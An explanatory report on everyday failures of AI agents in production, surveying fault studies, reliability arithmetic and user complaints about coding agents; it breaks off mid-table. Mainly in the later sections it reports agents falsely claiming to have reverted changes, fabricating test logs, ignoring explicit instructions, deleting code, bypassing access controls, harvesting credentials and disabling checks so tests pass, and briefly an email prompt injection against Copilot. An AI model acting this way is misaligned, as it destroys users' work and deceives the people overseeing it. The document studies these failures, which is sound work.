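# Everyday failures of AI agents in production, and what incident reporting shows and hides

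## Agents, faults and incidents: the terms and the basic arithmetic

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which software tools to call and then acts on the results. Besides answering in text, as a chatbot does, an agent can change a file, query a database, send an email or move money. Businesses use agents to write and repair code, answer customers and carry out routine office work. An agent is in production when real users or business processes depend on what it does. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent into production.

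Agents in production can fail as any software does, when a connection drops, a password expires or a restart wipes out half-finished work. They can also fail because of the model, which may invent an order number or report that a job is finished when it isn't.

### One task from request to result

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds, and a customer writes that a £38 lamp arrived broken. A scheduler, a timer program, starts the agent every fifteen minutes. The agent software collects the new message, adds the shop's standing instructions (refund damaged goods, but ask a human about refunds above £50) and any notes earlier runs saved in memory, and sends all the text to the model. The model replies with a request to look up the order. This is a tool call, which is a request to other software, such as a shell command, a database query or a call to an API (an interface that lets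 one program use another). The agent software checks that the agent has permission to read orders, runs the query and adds the answer to the end of the text. The model reads the longer text and chooses the next step.

A few rounds later, the model calls the payment service to refund £38. The amount is under the approval limit, so the call goes through; the agent software would hold a £380 refund for a sofa until a member of staff approved it. The model then writes to the customer, closes the ticket and saves a note in memory so that the next run does not issue the refund again. The trace of the run is the step-by-step record of what the agent read, decided and did.

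*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness" that builds the model's input, calls tools, tracks state and schedules checks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word "scaffolding" for much the same code. The plainer term "agent software" covers everything around the model: prompts, memory, tool connections, scheduling and permissions. Any of these can break while the model works normally. A better model might not help, for example, when a coding agent fails to fix a bug because it does not observe all the error messages in the terminal, a case described by Ezell and colleagues.

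### From fault to incident

A fault is a defect or condition that can cause a failure, such as a wrong file path or an expired credential. A failure occurs when the system does not do what it was supposed to do. A fault can exist long before it causes a failure. If the shop's payment credential expires on Sunday and nobody asks for a refund until Tuesday, the failure comes two days after the fault. Wang and colleagues, who borrow their terms from the engineering of dependable computers, place an error between the two. An error is a deviation in the system's state, such as a false note in memory, that may or may not lead to a failure.

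An incident is a failure, or a set of linked failures, that caused harm or disruption and that someone recorded as an event. If the agent refunds 300 customers twice overnight and the shop writes this up, that is an incident. If a clerk spots the duplicates before the money leaves the account, it is a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions vary, and Ezell and colleagues count any event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, recorded or not. The OECD definition they quote lists the qualifying harms, including injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights and damage to property. The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A customer who waits three extra days for £38 has experienced a failure, but whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition,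 so two sources may give different counts.

It also matters whether anyone was harmed and whether anyone meant to cause trouble. Ezell and colleagues describe how security testers extracted sensitive data from Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent by hiding instructions in an email. The test showed that an attack could cause harm. Ezell and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left it unusable. This was realised harm, meaning harm that a real person or organisation suffered. It was also a failure without an attacker, meaning that it happened during normal use, with nobody trying to mislead or misuse the agent.

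The hardest failures to count are silent ones, in which every automatic check passes. For example, a ticket is closed even though the customer never received the money. Operators' records contain such cases, and a controlled experiment suggests one reason they go unnoticed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models and planted faults in the tools in most of them. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault (some of the tools produce genuine errors of their own), so the 58.8% overstates how well they detected wrong values. Adding an instruction to check every result did not improve detection. The models were smaller or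 older than the leading ones of autumn 2026, and the exact percentages may well have changed since. The gap is not very surprising, because an agent can read an error message but has to work out for itself that a number is wrong.

### One symptom, three causes

Suppose the refund call fails and the log shows one line, "refund rejected". *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) uses a similar failed tool call to introduce its taxonomy of agent failures. The example is hypothetical, but it applies easily to the shop.

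The model may have invented the payment reference. The reference may have been correct and the payment service down. Or the order database may have returned a record with half the reference missing, and the agent may have copied the partial reference into its request without checking.

The customer sees the same thing each time, but the repairs have little in common. The shop can prevent invented references by making the agent software reject any reference that does not appear in the order record. An outage requires monitoring and a rule for trying again later, and rewriting the model's instructions will not restore the payment service. The garbled record requires work on both the database and the agent, since a correct reply from the database or a check by the agent would each have prevented the failure. A shop that files all of these under "tool failure" learns little about what to fix.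 Someone needs the trace to tell them apart, because a customer's complaint, or a news story based on one, would not contain enough information.

Retrying after an outage can repeat an action that already succeeded. A payment service can complete a refund and then lose the connection before its confirmation arrives. The agent can't distinguish this from a refund that never happened, and if it tries again, the customer is paid twice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, UndoBench, in which naive retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. Ordinary programs avoid this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat. In an agent, the model writes the request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key.

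### The arithmetic of long tasks

Most useful tasks take many steps. Suppose a task has n independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task. The task then succeeds with probability p^n. With 50 steps at 99% each, that is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. With 20 steps at 95% each, it is about 0.36.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
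|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to calculate the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to s. This is about ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the chance that each step succeeds. For an even chance of success, the limit is 69 steps at 99% per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows about ten times as many steps. Production work usually demands much better than an even chance. For a 50-step job to succeed 99 times in 100, each step can fail only about once in 5,000 tries.

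All of this rests on assumptions that real agents break, and they break them in both directions.

Multiplying the success rates of single steps assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so multiplication predicts success in a quarter of runs. If the same coin toss decides both steps, half of runs succeed. If heads lets only the first step succeed and tails only the second, none do. The paper concludes that confidence in single steps, even when accurate, cannot simply be multiplied to give confidence in the whole run. The shop can expect its failures to be closer to the case where one toss decides both steps. If its refund calls fail 5% of the time because the payment service is down on 5% of nights, a night with twenty refunds has a 95% chance of no failures, while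 the formula gives 36%. The average number of failed calls is the same, but the failures are concentrated on the nights when the service is down.

Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. If two services each work 95% of the time and fail independently, both fail in only 1 of 400 attempts. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) warns that two providers in the same region, using the same model and data source, may fail together, in which case the backup helps much less. The same problem can arise when a second model checks the first one's work from the same inputs.

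Agents also catch and repair some of their errors, which the formula rules out. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small model that uses illustrative numbers. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 5% of runs are still error-free after 100 steps. If the agent also has a 25% chance at each step of noticing and removing an error, about 60% are error-free at the end. The step error rate is the same in both cases, so a deployer who knows only that rate can say little about how many runs will end without errors.

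Other errors affect later steps. Wang and colleagues describe a test run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting those turns as 81 independent mistakes would be wrong.

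Sinha and colleagues found experimental evidence that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. They had models keep a running sum of numbers from a list, then rewrote the conversation to include errors. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it does not apply to all agents.

Field-wide averages are harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs by ten models, with average success falling from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones. It interprets the decline as faster than p^n and attributes this to correlated errors. That explanation looks incomplete, because correlation between steps with fixed success rates tends to raise the chance that all of them succeed, as the coin example shows. A per-step success rate that falls after a mistake would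 produce a decline faster than p^n. On the longest tasks the average was 52.1%, so the decline did not continue.

A related dispute is whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, so that doubling the task's length squares the probability of success. He based this on data from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. In February 2026 he changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

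Zhao (2026) replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such data cannot show this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a deployer's jobs are easy, with a 99.9% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 95% chance. Twenty-step jobs then succeed 67% of the time on average. Squaring that predicts 45% for forty-step jobs, but the true average is 54%. The agent seems to grow more reliable as it works, even though no step became safer. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate real improvement from differences in difficulty, and in METR's repeated runs Zhao found no evidence that the failure rate per step declines. That result comes from a single-author preprint and depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data.

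Near the end of his revision, Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task an agent can complete 99 times in 100. For deployers, the practical lesson may be that extrapolation is close to guesswork at the reliability much production work needs. There is no good substitute for running the actual task many times and counting how often the agent succeeds.

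### What a deployer can learn from other people's failures

Most deployers can't run enough trials to see the rare and expensive failures, so they look at what has gone wrong elsewhere. The failures they find are a selected sample, because somebody had to notice each one, think it worth recording, and be willing to publish it.

Selection affects careful research too. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed test runs and found that in 72% of them, the trace contained evidence against the agent's mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, and no one checked how well its labels agreed with a human's. The more basic limit is that the sample contains only failed runs. It leaves out runs in which an agent noticed the evidence, corrected itself and finished the job, so the figures don't measure how often agents overlook such evidence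 in general.

Published incidents alone can't establish a failure rate. That also requires the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. Forty reports of deleted databases would be alarming if agents had touched databases a thousand times, but much less so if they had done so a billion times. Causes are often missing too, because incident databases (public collections of incident records, compiled mostly from news stories and other published accounts) seldom include traces or the model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues attribute this to voluntary reporting, since such material is often sensitive.

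Deployers can use publicly known failures to learn about the risk of running an agent, but each kind of evidence captures different failures. The evidence includes public bug reports, users' complaints, operators' own records, controlled tests, incident databases, legally required reports and surveys of practitioners. It also includes accounts of single incidents, such as postmortems (written analyses of what happened, why, and what was changed).

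## What public bug reports show about faults in agent software

When agent software breaks, developers often report it in public. Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can open an "issue" describing a problem or submit a "pull request" proposing a change to the code. A good issue contains the error message and the steps that led to it. The discussion may identify the cause, and the pull request that closes the issue shows the repair.

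Public bug reports connect a fault, the failure it caused and its repair more clearly than most other public sources. Four studies from 2026 use these reports, or the code stored beside them, to work out what goes wrong in agent software. Many of the problems they find are ordinary, such as a service that doesn't respond, a package that won't install or a message in the wrong format. None of the studies can show how often these problems affect working agents.

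### From search results to coded faults

Researchers usually start with a keyword search, remove irrelevant results, and read the rest, assigning each fault or failure to a category, a step they call coding. Li and colleagues combined phrases such as "agentic workflow" with words such as "bug", "timeout" and "crash", and got about 7,000 hits, which included 5,313 distinct issues and pull requests. Text matching and cleaning reduced these to 995, of which 467 contained a usable account of a failure. Many of the 467 described several failures, so a language model split the discussions into single steps and people checked the divisions. This produced 1,196 failures from 229 projects.

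Two people can read the same report differently. To measure how often they agree, researchers have them label the same cases independently and then calculate Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree on every case. Suppose two coders sort 100 failures into "the agent's fault" and "not the agent's fault", and each puts 50 in each group. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 85, kappa is (85 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.70.

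In a pilot, the coders working with Li and colleagues reached a kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of only about 0.3 to 0.4. After the team had refined its definitions, a second person relabelled 150 of the GitHub failures. Kappa was then 0.71 for who or what was responsible and 0.65 for the exact type of failure. An agreement of 0.65 is respectable for a list of 65 types, but small differences between neighbouring types don't mean much, while large ones are less likely to result from inconsistent labelling.

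### The gap between research papers and GitHub

The largest differences appear when Li and colleagues compare their GitHub collection with 397 failures from research papers, sorted into the same categories.

| Type of failure | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external API or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Input has the wrong format | 0.0% | 5.4% |
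| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning fails | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| The agent fails to acquire knowledge it needs | 5.3% | 2.4% |

Only eight of the 1,196 GitHub failures were planning failures, while 315 came from an external API or tool.

The study also places each failure in a grid. The columns are five stages of a task: the model's training and other inherited conditions, understanding the goal, planning, execution, and writing the final answer. The rows are six capabilities: perception, learning (which includes memory), reasoning, action on the outside world, self-regulation, and interaction with people or other agents. If the shop's refund agent plans to issue a refund before checking the order, the failure belongs under planning and reasoning. If it sends a refund request with a malformed amount, the failure belongs under execution and action. If it keeps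 resending a request that the payment service has rejected, the failure belongs under execution and self-regulation.

Execution accounts for 77.3% of the GitHub failures and 30.7% of those from papers. Failures classified under both execution and action make up 64.8% of the GitHub failures that the coders could place in the grid, compared with 14.1% for the papers. Self-regulation accounts for about 12% of the failures in each collection.

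Li and colleagues attribute 61% of the failures in that large group to conditions outside the agent, such as an API that has changed or gone down, so the group's size doesn't show that agents in practice mostly fail by acting badly. They looked at 50 cases more closely and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 were external failures, and developers fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were the agent's own failures, and developers fixed four in the agent and three through configuration, framework or documentation changes. Seventeen cases are too few to show which repairs work, but they fit the idea that similar-looking failures need different repairs.

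The gap between papers and GitHub changes little with which projects or papers are counted. For the execution stage, it stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when the researchers left out the ten largest projects or capped each project's contribution. It was about the same when they kept only the 22 papers that studied language-model agents empirically.

Even so, Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a difference in how often these failures occur. They cannot tell from their data whether a failure never happened or went unreported, and there are several reasons to expect a gap in reporting. A researcher who builds a planning test will find planning failures, but a developer may never recognise a poor plan that still produces an answer. Developers do get an error message when an API is down, and they can repair a broken connection, whereas few can retrain the model. The categories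 also depend on where people looked, as 63% of the GitHub failures have no counterpart in MAST, an earlier taxonomy that researchers built from runs of multi-agent systems.

The method probably adds to the gap. Search terms such as "timeout" and "crash" find failures that happen while software is running. The coding rules also assign a failure to the stage where the defect arose if the evidence shows this, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. If a bad plan leads to a rejected tool call and the report contains only the error, the rules tend to place the failure under execution. A paper with a full trace is more likely to place it under planning.

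The GitHub searches ended in mid-2025. Better models may have reduced the share of tool misuse since then, but they would not have affected outages.

### Faults inside agent frameworks

Much of the software around a model comes from frameworks, which are ready-made components for building agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 Python projects, each with at least 30 issues and more than 1,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). The researchers collected 13,602 closed issues and accepted pull requests. A language model did the final filtering, and in one check its output matched a human's judgement in about 85% of cases, so the total is not an exact count of faults. The detailed findings come from a random sample of 385 that two of the researchers read and coded.

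The study divides the faults into 34 types under four dimensions. System infrastructure and reliability is the largest, with 155 faults, followed by reasoning and control with 86, context and memory with 67, and tools and integration with 62. These add up to 370 rather than 385, so the shares are approximate. The study's abstract lists five dimensions and 13 classes of symptom, but its results contain four and 12, so the abstract probably describes an earlier version.

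One fault from each dimension shows how unglamorous most of them are.

- **Infrastructure:** The CrewAI framework required a package called uvloop, which does not support Windows. Installation failed for Windows users. The usual repair is to drop the requirement on that system or replace the package.
- **Reasoning and control:** An update to OpenAI's client software removed support for a setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework still sent with each request. The requests failed, so agents could not reach their model. A developer can repair this by changing the request, or by staying on the old client version until the code catches up.
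- **Context and memory:** In the Haystack framework, a method returned nothing when the next piece of code needed a group of values, and the program crashed. The remedy is to check the result before passing it on and to handle the empty case.
- **Tools and integration:** The configuration of MindsDB, a tool that connects models to databases, contained a wrong file path for a secure connection. The database connection broke. Here the repair is simply to correct the path.

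The AutoGen case is classed under the reasoning and control dimension only because the model is in that part of the system, so the label doesn't mean that a model reasoned badly. More than half of the faults in that dimension (48 of 86) concern communication with the model, including wrong settings and miscounted text.

Shah and colleagues found only 11 faults in tool calling, about 3% of the total, whereas tool and API failures dominate the GitHub collection of Li and colleagues. Both studies draw on GitHub, but one counts faults in the software and the other failures. An hour-long outage at a payment service is a failure for everyone who relies on it, but the framework may have no defect to fix.

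The most common causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and dependency drift (22%), in which a package the project relies on changes. Faulty handling of an agent's state was third (14%). Most symptoms were easy to notice, such as data that failed a validity check or a program that stopped. Odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or losing context, often occurs without a crash, and only 24 of 352 cases involved it.

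To study how faults spread between components, Shah and colleagues looked for labels that tend to occur together. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 cases in which a package would not install, and faulty state handling caused half of the 24 cases of odd behaviour. Several types of fault could make a run stop midway. These patterns could help someone decide where to look first.

The paper describes these links as paths along which failures spread, but its method can't establish that. The method counts how often the same people gave two labels to the same report, and doesn't trace an error from one component to the next. Some links also rest on very few cases. For example, the paper cites a link between failed login requests and faulty renewal of credentials with a "lift" of 181.5, meaning that the labels occurred together 181.5 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. In a sample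 of 385, a lift that high is possible only if neither label appears more than twice.

The researchers then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each of the 34 types of fault was in practice. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of the developers said that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. This is limited evidence that the categories are real, because the researchers had invited leading contributors to the same projects, along with members of online forums, and some respondents may have been judging a summary of their own bug reports. The relevance ratings also don't measure how often each type of fault occurs.

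The developers' comments on what was missing are more informative. They described agents that declared success even though the code did not compile, workflows that stalled waiting for human approval, and agents that kept calling an API after finishing the task. One mentioned output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". Such failures are harder to find by searching for errors.

### Faults in the connection between agents and tools

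Connecting an agent to its tools used to require custom code for each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides a common standard. The owner of a tool writes an MCP server, a small program that offers the tool in a standard form. The application that runs the agent, called the host, connects to the server and gets a list of the tools it offers. When the model chooses a tool, the host sends the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. With MCP, the refund shop could connect its order database and payment service in the same way.

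Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, narrowed 13,555 projects that implement an MCP server to 279 and found 3,282 usable bug reports in them. Only 407 of these reports, about one in eight, concerned MCP itself. Of the rest, the largest group, with 457 reports, concerned user interfaces, and 77 reports fell into a group specific to agents.

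The researchers read all 407 reports, set aside 24 whose cause or authenticity they couldn't determine, and gave the rest 419 labels, since some reports described more than one fault. Of these labels, 32% concerned the server's interaction with its tools, 29% its interaction with the host, and 27% its own setup. Documentation and general programming errors made up the remainder. Missing or incompatible packages accounted for 49 labels, and incompatibilities with an operating system or other platform accounted for another 21, two thirds of them on Windows.

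A typical fault at the boundary between a server and its host comes from logging. Many servers send their replies to the host through standard output, the channel to which programs normally print text. If a developer adds a line that prints a diagnostic message, the message gets mixed in with the replies. The host tries to read it as part of the protocol and fails, although the tool itself works. Sending diagnostic messages somewhere else, such as to a file, fixes the problem.

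Five labels, about 1% of the total, were for tools that recorded an operation as successful when it had not had the intended effect. Silent failures like these are easy to miss, so the true share may be higher.

The study gives some evidence that the number of bug reports is a poor guide to what developers experience. Taraghi and colleagues surveyed people who work with MCP and found that two thirds had encountered problems in handling a tool's response, more than for any other fault. These problems account for only 18 of the 419 labels. The two figures measure different things, since in the survey a person who has met a fault once counts the same as one who meets it every day. Still, ranking faults by the number of bug reports would have put this one well down the list.

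### Agents that lose their state

In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) searched the code of agent systems that run in containers for missing safeguards, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. A container packages a program with what it needs to run, and a platform such as Docker can start, stop or replace it as part of normal operation. This works well for programs that keep nothing of value inside the container.

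Agents often hold information that needs to survive a restart. Suppose the shop's agent is holding the £380 sofa refund until a member of staff approves it, and has just recorded that it refunded the lamp. If the program keeps this information only in memory, a restart erases it. The sofa refund disappears from the queue, and the agent may refund the lamp again.

The researchers compared the documentation of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, with that of three container platforms. They used the conflicts they found to derive 14 guarantees that a deployment must provide for an agent to survive ordinary events such as restarts. They then checked 433 public projects that include files for running a LangGraph agent in a container.

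| Event | Safeguard | Projects assessed | Safeguard missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Saved state survives | 265 | 99 (37%) |
| Replacement of the container | Saved state survives | 265 | 110 (42%) |
| Restart during a pause for human input | Paused run survives | 56 | 23 (41%) |
| Forced stop | Interrupted background work resumes | 61 | 54 (89%) |
| Normal shutdown | Running work has time to finish | 8 | 8 (100%) |

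Replacing a container does more damage than restarting it because replacement also discards the files inside. Eleven projects would keep their state through a restart but lose it when the operator installed an update. The shutdown problem arises because, by default, LangGraph's production server gives running work up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker forces a container to stop after 10. All eight projects had left Docker's limit unchanged.

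Mastouri and colleagues tested whether the missing safeguards cause real failures by running 12 of the systems and restarting, replacing or stopping them, repeating each test three times. They had predicted 16 failures from the code, and 14 occurred. The other two predictions concerned one system, whose ready-made server software contained protections that its public code did not show. They expected some systems to cope, and all seven of those with a clear test result did. In one of the other tests, resubmitting an interrupted request made the agent repeat an action it had already taken outside the system, much like the shop's double refund.

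This is stronger evidence than a count of bug reports because it also includes projects that handle restarts properly, so it can show what share of projects have the fault. The 37% is the share of projects that would lose state if they restarted, not the share of runs that lose it, and the study doesn't show how often the projects restart or whether anyone depends on them. The figures also apply to only one framework.

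The researchers also searched project histories for repairs and found 122, of which 78% changed only the application's code. The developer of MemCoach, one of the 12 test systems, made the most common type of repair by replacing storage in the program's memory with a database file, so that saved sessions could survive a restart. In the tests, MemCoach resumed a paused run after restarting.

About a third of the repairs were incomplete. Of the 13 repairs meant to let running work finish before a shutdown, 11 set the agent to finish its work but left the ten-second limit unchanged. The failure can therefore happen again whenever the work takes longer than ten seconds, even though the project's history records it as fixed.

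### What public trackers leave out

All four studies depend on public code, and three required a minimum number of stars. They miss the software that a bank or retailer builds for its own use, unless the company's staff report a fault in an open-source component. Such companies may use the same frameworks, but outsiders cannot see what goes wrong with their own data, permissions and procedures.

Faults that nobody notices or reports are also missing. A team that fixes its agent by rewriting an instruction or removing a permission has little reason to publish the change. Searches can also miss public repairs. Mastouri and colleagues checked 100 of the roughly 6,900 records their screening had rejected and found one repair it had missed. At that rate, the screening would have missed several dozen repairs, compared with the 122 they found, but an estimate based on one case is very rough.

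The filters that make a collection of bug reports reliable can remove failures that matter to people who run agents. Taraghi and colleagues discarded 309 reports that developers had closed as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Shah and colleagues also excluded problems that nobody could reproduce, along with users' mistakes in setting up the software. These exclusions make sense in a study of defects, but an agent's failures may be especially hard to reproduce because it can behave differently each time it runs. A wrong setting can also stop a refund, just as a bug can.

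The main difficulty is that the bugs developers report are only a proxy for the failures operators see. In Shah and colleagues' sample of 385 cases, 234 come from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications. About 17% of the symptoms they counted were errors in building or installing the software, which may take up a developer's afternoon without ever affecting a customer. A defect in a popular framework also counts only once, though it might affect thousands of agents or none.

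These studies are therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating risk. A deployer can restart an agent halfway through a job, disconnect an API or send it a badly formatted reply, and see what happens. None of the four studies measured harm to people who relied on an agent, although users of coding agents report damage in public issue trackers.

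## What users of coding agents report about damage during ordinary work

People who use coding agents also complain on public issue trackers when an agent has deleted their files, run up a bill or claimed to have finished work it had not done. These complaints are more likely to describe actual harm than most framework defect reports, because the writer has usually lost something. They are also a more selective sample, since someone who has lost a day's work has more reason to write than someone who has lost a minute.

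Two studies from 2026 collected such complaints. Recorded coding sessions provide a partial check, because they include problems that nobody filed as a complaint.

### From 16,586 issues to 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, began with 19 AI coding systems and kept 13, including Anthropic's Claude Code. They collected 16,586 issues from the systems' public trackers. Three language models voted on relevance, leaving 789 issues. Three people then read those and removed setup errors, feature requests presented as safety concerns, and bugs with no practical impact. That left 547 failures, about 3.3% of the issues collected. All of them concern unintended harm during normal use, so the set is meant to exclude attacks.

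The researchers sorted the failures into 33 types under seven dimensions, such as system safety, security and privacy, and trust and transparency. One failure can have several labels. In 221 of the 547 failures (40%), the agent ignored an explicit instruction or constraint. Agents carried out a destructive operation, such as deleting code, in 134 (24%) and got around access controls in 100 (18%).

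Of the 185 papers the researchers reviewed, only two covered any of these three types, and both covered ignored instructions. Ten covered copyright violations, which appeared in only one complaint.

Two annotators trained on 100 complaints before they began labelling separately. In tests on 30 and 39 further complaints, their labels agreed almost perfectly with the lead researcher's (kappa 0.93 and 1.00). This suggests the team applied its categories consistently, but it doesn't show whether the users described events accurately.

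Al Hasan and Biswas also scored the severity of the failures from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a trivial matter of style, 2 means code that became harder to maintain, and 3 means hidden damage, such as security checks disabled so that tests would pass. A score of 4 (high) means severe damage that is repairable with a lot of manual work, and 5 (critical) means immediate, irreversible harm. Of the 547 failures, they scored 176 as high and 150 as critical, a total of 326 (60%).

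The system worked worse or stopped working in 411 of the 547 cases (75%). Users lost data in 170 (31%), suffered a security breach in 101 (18%) and lost money in 48 (9%). These groups overlap. At least one example of harm looks more like a near miss. To illustrate lost functionality, the paper describes an agent that relied on an eight-day-old notes file, concluded that a working login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding it. The agent later wrote that it "would have broken a working production system", which implies that it had not.

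### A $2,400 database for 35 megabytes

One developer asked Claude Code to set up a 35-megabyte development dataset, roughly the size of ten phone photographs, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The agent did not check the size of the data, the cost of the options or the developer's existing services. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning about the price, and it created unnecessary duplicates of other services.

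The task appeared to be complete, but six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. The database, at $375 a month, accounted for $2,250 of that.

The expensive database was a valid choice, so Azure returned no error. Monitoring for crashes or failed requests would also have missed it, which makes this a silent failure. A spending alert would probably have caught it in the first month. Requiring approval for any new service above a certain price could have prevented it, just as the refund shop's £50 limit holds back large refunds.

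The researchers' "critical" score covers losses that differ a lot in size and kind. They gave it to this case, although the loss built up over half a year and their definition requires immediate harm. They also gave it to an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code.

### A reversal that never happened

In a complaint dated 30 September 2025, a user described asking an agent to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The user told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the service failed to start.

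When the user objected, the agent replied that it had reverted the file and that a "git diff" showed no changes, but the unwanted changes were still there. Git is a program that keeps earlier versions of code, and "git diff" lists the differences between versions.

The agent had also added a library for Amazon's storage service without checking that it would run on Cloudflare. The library didn't run there, and the live service crashed. The user had to urgently restore an earlier version and reported losing several hours.

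These failures need different safeguards. Making the configuration file read-only would have blocked the first change, as long as the agent could not alter the permission. Neither a read-only file nor strict obedience would have prevented the crash, because the agent caused it by adding code. A trial run on the same platform might have caught it. The false claim was the easiest to check, since the agent software could run the comparison itself and show the result beside the agent's message. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly recommend that tools tie an agent's claims to evidence such as command records and file comparisons.

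The complaint doesn't explain how the false claim arose. The agent may have tried to revert the file and misread the result, or it may never have tried, and only a trace could show which.

### False claims and their causes

The researchers used three labels for misleading reports of success. They applied "deception" to 86 failures in which the agent claimed, without support, to have done or investigated something. They applied "fabrication" to 53 in which the agent also forged evidence, such as a test log, and "false assurance" to 50 in which it confidently presented a flawed or unchecked solution as sound. The labels describe what the agent wrote, and the researchers make no claim about what the model intended.

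The counts for the three labels add up to 189, but one failure can have more than one label, so between 86 and 189 of the 547 failures (16% to 35%) involved a misleading report. The individual counts are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers separately coded what agents did during each type of task, they counted 60 fabrications in bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the whole taxonomy. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts.

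The researchers also assigned contributing factors, again allowing several per failure.

| Contributing factor | Failures | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gave the main task priority over an explicit instruction | 244 | 45% |
| It treated sensitive files or functions like ordinary ones | 141 | 26% |
| It acted on a false picture of the system | 136 | 25% |
| It set up a tool or API wrongly | 134 | 24% |
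| It removed the sign of a problem and left the cause | 122 | 22% |
| It failed to retrieve relevant earlier information | 105 | 19% |
| It mistook harmless work for a policy violation | 15 | 3% |

The clearest example of the second factor is a complaint about an agent that a user had asked to debug an authorisation error. The agent searched the user's computer for credentials, found them in a settings file and put them into a network request. Asking for a test credential would have been safer. The fifth factor covers cases such as an agent that commented out code to make errors about mismatched data disappear.

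These factors are interpretations of complaints, and the evidence for them is fairly weak. Some of it comes from agents' explanations when users confronted them, such as one agent's statement that it had been "taking shortcuts". A model can write a plausible explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The researchers looked more closely at 15 failures and attributed nine to the model and six to the surrounding software, a result they describe as preliminary.

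In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic traced these symptoms, which could be mistaken for signs of a weak model, to a bug in the agent software that kept dropping the model's earlier reasoning from later requests. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, it was one of three separate product changes behind a wider drop in quality, and the company had fixed all three by 20 April.

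### Overwritten and deleted files

Users can describe file damage more easily than an agent's reasoning, because they can usually say which file is gone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", in which an agent acts without asking for approval. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. They cover 13 coding agents, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61).

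Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed damage, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without any demonstrated effect. The researchers analysed the consequences in the first two groups, which total 207 reports. The percentages below exclude reports where the answer was unknown, so each is based on 207 reports or fewer.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the reports where the answer is known |
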